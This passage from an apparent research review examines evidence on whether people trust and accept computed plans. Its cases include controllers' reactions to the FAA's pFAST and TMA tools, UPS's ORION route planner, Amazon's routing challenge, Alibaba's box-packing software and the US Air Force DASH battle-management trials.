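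Operators may find it harder to learn when a planner is wrong than when an alarm is wrong. A controller who spoke to Procter for the article in Stuff remembered being nervous when conflict alerts were introduced, but said that confidence came quickly as people learned the few situations in which the alerts were wrong. Controllers can often tell that an alert was false because they see the two aircraft pass safely, but when they reject a plan, nobody sees how it would have turned out. Another controller was interested in AI suggestions, "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea".

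### What military experts expect to distrust

In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) invited 13 coworkers at the American company Sonalysts to take a survey, and 12 completed it. The respondents had military backgrounds and command-and-control experience, and at least some had served in the Navy. The survey was mainly for designing a simulated environment for research on teams of people and AI, but one open question asked what would lead respondents to trust or distrust an autonomous teammate.

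One respondent said that understanding the software's logic would lead to trust, and that "Behaviors that contradict my understanding would break trust." Another said they would distrust erratic behavior, or a recommendation the team had never considered, especially if it came without a justification. Both answers fit the idea that unexpected plans reduce trust, but they came from only two of the 12 respondents.

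Of the other respondents, three wanted to understand the decision logic, two wanted transparent data, two wanted a record of good performance and two wanted the software to signal when a problem was beyond it. One respondent each worried about faulty information, biased data and software that acted without human involvement. Because the question was open-ended, people who didn't mention surprise may still have disliked it.

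Some respondents wanted surprises. One suggested behaviors that were "both expected and not expected, but correct for the situation" when asked what the simulated teammates should be like. Another hoped that autonomous systems would find new insights in large amounts of data.

McCarthy and colleagues note that the respondents had little or no experience with autonomous agents. Their examples of autonomous technology included Google Maps, Siri and lane-departure warnings. None of the respondents was judging a real plan, so the survey shows what experienced military people think would affect their trust, but not what happens when a planner gives them a plan they didn't expect.

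### How Mars rover teams share their reasons

Experts who plan together can ask for reasons and change their minds before the plan is final. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who helped operate NASA's Curiosity rover, six of whom had also worked on its successor, Perseverance. The researchers asked how scientists and engineers agree on a rover's next plan, which usually covers one Martian day.

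The interviewees' descriptions were sorted into three roles. "Bridge builders", who accounted for 40% of the quotes, explain scientists' aims to engineers and help the two groups compromise. "Efficiency optimizers" (31%) point out constraints and narrow down the options. "Corporate knowledge gluers" (28%) keep people up to date, clear up misunderstandings and explain each option's trade-offs. These percentages don't measure how much each role improves a plan.

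One interviewee warns colleagues when a plan uses too much power and something has to be cut. Another gives some colleagues only the facts and tells others which option seems right. A scientist who loses an observation in this way can find out which constraint ruled it out and argue for cutting something else, whereas an operator using OPS-USERS could learn only that a task didn't fit.

The rover teams also work out what they want as they go. Scientists start with rough ideas of what they could observe and what resources they will have. As data arrive and engineers run simulations, the scientists compare possible plans and revise their priorities. Chan and colleagues contrast this with the common assumption in automated planning research that people can state their intent fully in advance.

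This is also a problem for model reconciliation. In the rover teams, a surprising plan may reveal that the scientists hadn't yet decided how much one observation was worth compared with another. More facts about the rover wouldn't settle that. The scientists would have to choose, and the planner's objective function would have to change to match.

The interviews didn't test whether any of this increases trust in software, and a drone operator with 30 seconds to approve a plan has no time to discuss it. But some of that discussion could happen before the mission. Operators could review sample plans, say which ones they would reject and why, and help set the planner's weights.

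## Planners in daily use

Companies that issue computed plans every day can learn from their own records how often people depart from a plan and what happens when they do, which interviews can't show. They publish little of what they find. Delivery routing is a good place to start because drivers' handheld computers can log the time and place of each delivery.

A delivery driver isn't much like a drone operator, however. The driver handles one vehicle, sees the street directly and has to carry out the plan as well as judge it. Whether drivers follow a plan is also weak evidence of whether they trust it. A driver may skip a stop because a truck is blocking the road, or follow a route that seems foolish because the company requires it.

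### ORION's first routes

The delivery company UPS calls its route planner ORION (On Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation). Holland, Levis and colleagues, who helped develop it at UPS, describe the work in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017). ORION computes the order in which a driver should deliver the packages already in the van, usually over 140 to 160 stops. UPS expected all of its roughly 55,000 US drivers to be using it by the end of 2016.

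Before ORION, drivers followed a "base route", a fixed path through every street in their area, and workers loaded the vans in that order. Drivers adjusted the path as they went, since some streets had no deliveries on a given day.

The first version of the software ignored the base route and looked for the cheapest order of stops that met every delivery deadline. A UPS team tested it by following the computed routes in a car. After several months of tests and improvements, the team concluded that drivers couldn't use the routes. The developers got 12 months to prove the idea or shut the project down.

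Holland and colleagues found several causes. The order of stops changed from day to day and did not account for how workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have had to hunt for packages. The software scheduled many business deliveries for late in the day, when drivers had to collect outgoing packages there anyway. This could save a visit, but businesses expected their deliveries early. The map also put some customers in the wrong place and gave wrong travel times.

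A driver who called these routes senseless would have been right. The routes scored well only because the objective function left out factors such as time spent searching the van, and because some distances were wrong. Explaining the routes to drivers would have exposed these faults but not fixed them.

### Putting the base route back

UPS had few written rules about what made a route good, so the team spent months building routes by hand to find out. They decided to bring back the base route, but loosely. From past deliveries, they worked out a usual range of positions for each customer, such as third to tenth on the route. The new formula adds up four costs:

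total cost = travel + waiting + lateness penalties + penalties for positions outside the usual range

Suppose the last penalty is $1 per position, so moving a customer from tenth to fourteenth would add $4 in penalties. The software would make the move if it saved $6 in travel, but not if it saved $3. (The figures are invented, and the example leaves out the effect on other customers.) The team also added penalties to discourage left turns and zigzagging across busy streets.

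The change made ORION's routes more explicable, because they looked more like the ones drivers knew. Following the base route also has practical value when workers have loaded the van in that order, so UPS wasn't simply accepting worse plans to gain trust, as the trust-aware robot did. Holland and colleagues credit the change with both fixing some of the problems and helping drivers adjust, but they don't separate the two effects.

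They also report that, on average, ORION adjusts the base route better than drivers do. In one example, its route was 30 miles shorter than the driver's, partly because it visited two neighborhoods once each instead of twice. UPS expected ORION to save 100 million miles a year, or about 7 miles per driver per working day, and put the annual savings at $300 million to $400 million, against a total cost of $295 million to build and deploy it.

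These figures are UPS's own and come from a paper that ORION's developers prepared for a prize competition. A UPS finance group with no stake in the project verified the savings, which makes them more credible, but this was still an internal check.

### Getting drivers to use ORION

Jack Levis of UPS told Esri, a mapping software company, that deploying ORION took about twice as much effort as building it, because UPS had to get 50,000 drivers to use it. Each driver first took two simulated ORION rides in their own van. Managers played a game in which they tried to find a cheaper order of stops than the computer's. A manager who thought another order was better could try it and see what it cost, much as an operator might ask a planner why it hadn't chosen a different plan.

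Users who didn't understand a route could press a key to send it to UPS's operations research group, which analyzed it and replied. These submissions also helped the group improve the algorithm and find errors in the data. Before a route went live, a member of the deployment team spent an average of six days correcting its data and maps and training people to use it.

Holland and colleagues don't report how often drivers departed from ORION's routes or how much drivers trusted the routes, so it is hard to know which of these measures worked. They write that "a small percentage" of drivers and managers still disliked ORION, and admit that it misses things a human would easily notice and that some drivers can beat it. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, UPS still encouraged drivers to use their own judgment in some situations.

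*Mistakes to look for in Orion*, an anonymous, undated web page written from a driver's point of view, claims that every driver has had a route that made no sense. It attributes these routes to mistakes in the data the local setup team entered. The page doesn't establish how common such mistakes were, but Holland and colleagues also name bad data as a major cause of the early failure.

### When the shortest route is slower

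Supply Chain Management Review's *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery* describes a year of data from a large soft drinks company, in which three out of four deliveries did not follow the planned sequence. The significance of that figure depends on how the researchers counted deviations. If they compared each stop's position with the plan, a driver who made the last delivery first and then followed the planned order would have had every stop counted as a deviation.

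Amazon acknowledges that its drivers also frequently depart from computed routes. Drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where to park and which stops go well together, and existing planners don't capture all of this. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), a team at Amazon Web Services, add that minimizing cost, time or distance doesn't necessarily produce the routes drivers prefer.

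In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a public competition to build this knowledge into software. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in five US metropolitan areas in 2018. Entrants trained their software on 6,112 of the routes. The software then had to put the stops on each of the other 3,072 routes in an order as close as possible to the driver's. The organizers received 45 final entries.

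An "optimal" route can be worse in practice than one that uses local knowledge. In the training data, the average route had 148 stops and took 8.1 hours, with 3.6 hours of travel and 4.5 hours at the stops. A route with 5% more travel time would add about 11 minutes. But if its order saved the driver five seconds per stop, perhaps because packages were easier to find or one parking space served two addresses, it would save about 12 minutes at the stops. The driver would finish slightly earlier on the route with more travel time, but a planner that minimizes only travel time would choose the other one.

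Drivers can also have bad habits, which software could learn if it copies them indiscriminately. Amazon therefore labeled each training route as low, medium or high quality, based on productivity, customer satisfaction and the driver's experience. All the test routes were high quality.

However, the data set gives the order in which drivers made their stops but not the order Amazon had planned, so it can't show how often drivers departed from the plan or whether doing so helped. On some of the high-quality routes, the driver may have followed the plan, in which case the entrants' software was partly learning to imitate Amazon's planner. Scoring entries by their similarity to past routes also didn't test whether the new sequences would save time or whether drivers would follow them.

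A drone operator is less likely than a delivery driver to know more about local conditions than the planner does, because much of what the operator sees comes from the drones. But the operator may know more about the mission, such as a change in the commander's priorities, or may judge better where to search, as some operators did in the OPS-USERS simulation.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on reducing harmful deviations from software instructions at the Chinese company Alibaba. The software tells warehouse workers which box to use for an order and in what sequence to pack the items. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower overall.

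Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the software doesn't and finds a better solution, such as putting a coat in a smaller box because it will squash flat. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't follow the instructions exactly or prefers not to. For example, a worker might take a larger box after failing to work out how six items fit into a tight one.

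The researchers developed an algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

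Because assignment was random, the new algorithm probably caused the improvement, whereas the effect of UPS's training and simulated rides is harder to establish. But the improvement was modest, as switches fell by only about a fifth and workers still moved nearly a quarter of the targeted packages to larger boxes.

The new algorithm worked by changing the plan rather than explaining it. The result also doesn't show that workers came to trust the software more, since a worker who can't fit the items into the box may still believe that the software found a way.

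Mission planners could use the same approach when a plan would overload the operator. If the best-scoring plan requires someone to identify three targets in the same minute, the operator may change it however much they trust the planner. A plan that spreads out those tasks might score slightly lower but work better.

### Three tools for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers resemble mission operators more closely than drivers or packers do, because they direct many aircraft without flying them. In *Controller Acceptance of New Air Traffic Control (ATC) Automation*, Meyer compares how US controllers received three tools from the Free Flight Program, a modernization effort by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Meyer worked for the program and had more than twenty years of field experience in air traffic control. The comparison relies on personal observation and gives no acceptance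 rates.

| Tool | What it gives controllers | How controllers received it |
|---|---|---|
| User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) | Warnings of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, and checks on route or altitude changes they are considering | Well |
| Traffic Management Advisor (TMA) | How much to delay each arriving aircraft | Well where they already spaced aircraft by time, with some resistance elsewhere |
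| Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) | A suggested runway and place in the arrival sequence for each aircraft | Poorly |

By June 2002, the FAA had successfully introduced two of the tools but had stopped installing pFAST. Meyer reports that all three had measurable benefits, such as shorter flights or more airport traffic, so good results alone weren't enough to win controllers over.

Meyer observed that controllers criticized a tool more when it seemed to have made a decision for them. pFAST's suggested runway appeared next to the aircraft on the radar screen, and controllers had to accept or reject it without knowing what factors it was based on. Meyer thinks controllers might have preferred a list of how many aircraft were already due to land on each runway. They would probably have sent the next aircraft to a less busy runway, as the software intended, but could have chosen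 another for a good reason without overruling a suggestion.

But controllers also objected to the suggestions themselves, saying that pFAST's sequencing was "not the way controllers would do it". At the facility that handles arrivals for Los Angeles, pFAST couldn't assign runways properly without significant changes to its algorithms. Controllers there put the useful information on separate displays and didn't use the automated decisions. The FAA concluded that the technology wasn't mature enough, partly because of controllers' feedback. pFAST is therefore a poor example of a good planner that lost trust only because its reasons were hidden.

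Meyer also suspects that some of the complaints about quality arose because controllers take pride in running a good arrival sequence, and pFAST threatened to take over that part of their job. Meyer had never used the tool but disliked the idea on first hearing how it worked. If Meyer is right, better plans or explanations might not have won these controllers over. This is speculation, and Meyer argues that controllers wouldn't have admitted to such feelings.

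A small group of controllers who helped develop pFAST did look forward to using it. They understood its algorithms and goals, so their enthusiasm fits the idea that people accept plans more readily when they know the planner's model. But they may have had other reasons to like a tool they helped design.

TMA met resistance where it required a new way of working. Controllers at some facilities usually kept arriving aircraft a set number of miles apart, but with TMA they had to delay each one by a specified time. Meyer recommends explaining the need for such a change separately from the tool, so that controllers don't blame the tool for it. In Los Angeles, a group of controllers practiced with TMA in simulations before the live test, and early feedback from the test was very positive.

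Meyer concludes that software can't gradually replace human judgment while the human is still involved. ORION seems to be a counterexample, because drivers kept making the deliveries while software took over choosing the order of their stops. But UPS required trained drivers to follow ORION's routes, whereas controllers could reject pFAST's suggestions. ORION's wide use is therefore only weak evidence that drivers accepted it willingly.

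### Plan quality in US Air Force trials

The US Air Force has been testing software that offers battle staff possible courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapons to use against a target and what support they need. The staff decide which course to follow. The trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), began in 2025.

Breaking Defense, a defense news site, reported the Air Force's initial findings from the first trial. A general gave Breaking Defense (2025) and other reporters figures on speed from the second trial, and the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) covers accuracy. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's official account of the third.

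| Trial | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | Staff with software handled twice as many problems | Three times as many valid solutions; the software's error rate was similar to people's |
| Second, summer 2025 | Software: 10 plans in about 8 seconds. People: 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Software about as accurate as people, though in one case only 70% of its recommendations were valid |
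| Third, September 2025 | Software: under a minute. People: about 19 minutes | Best tool: 97% of plans viable and tactically valid. People: 48% |

An operator might notice some of the mistakes the software made in the second trial. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, it sometimes proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. An operator who rejected such a plan could well have been right, even if it looked good by the software's own criteria.

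The third trial's results are much better, but the comparison favored the software. The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, described its limitations in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organizers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems involving land, sea, space and cyber operations as well as aircraft. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The developers of the best tool had also reorganized the briefing data so that their software could use it. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

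The 97% figure applies only to the best tool, and the published accounts don't give figures for the others. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so the organizers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. It is therefore unclear whether the tools had overcome the weakness seen in the second trial.

Even so, rejecting plans from a very good planner could do more harm than good. Out of 100 plans from the best tool, about three would be bad. An operator might spot all three but also reject some good plans by mistake, and write replacements that are viable 48% of the time. If the operator rejects two good plans, the five replacements will include an average of 2.4 viable plans, slightly more than the two rejected. If the operator rejects three good plans, the six replacements will include an average of 2.9, slightly fewer than the three rejected. Overriding this tool would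 therefore help only if the operator made very few mistakes. An operator who knew the type of mission better could make more mistakes and still improve the results.

### Acceptance in the Air Force trials

The published accounts contain much less evidence about whether operators accepted the software's plans. Henley writes that trust rose steadily during the third trial but gives no trust ratings or acceptance rates. Most of the evidence is testimony from one lieutenant, Ashley Nguyen, who was skeptical at first. She described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" and said that having a good starting point had increased her trust.

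This suggests a plan doesn't have to look perfect to earn trust, at least when operators can treat it as a draft. But the Air Force chose whom to quote in its publicity, and another participant might have had a worse experience. Nguyen also doesn't mention rejecting a plan that later turned out to be good.

In May 2026, a larger trial combined several tools that had previously worked separately. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that operators looked for weaknesses in the software's decision logic while its developers sat behind them and made changes. One captain said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. The number and quality of the plans also rose in the second week. The developers' changes may have caused this, but the operators had also gained practice with the tools.

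Working beside developers could itself build trust, because operators can ask about a strange plan and see the software change if they are right. Operators on a real mission are unlikely to have that opportunity.

In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the May data was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions. Researchers also collected data on workload and teamwork in the second trial, but the official account gives no figures. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later trial that collected workload data too. The Air Force announced that trial in September 2026, after it had ended. Workload isn't a measure of trust, since operators could find a tool easy to use and still doubt its plans.

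The Air Force already judges whether plans are viable, so future trials could measure acceptance with little extra work by recording which plans operators accept, change or reject, and why. The Air Force could then count how many of the rejected plans were viable and check whether operators rejected them because they looked strange.
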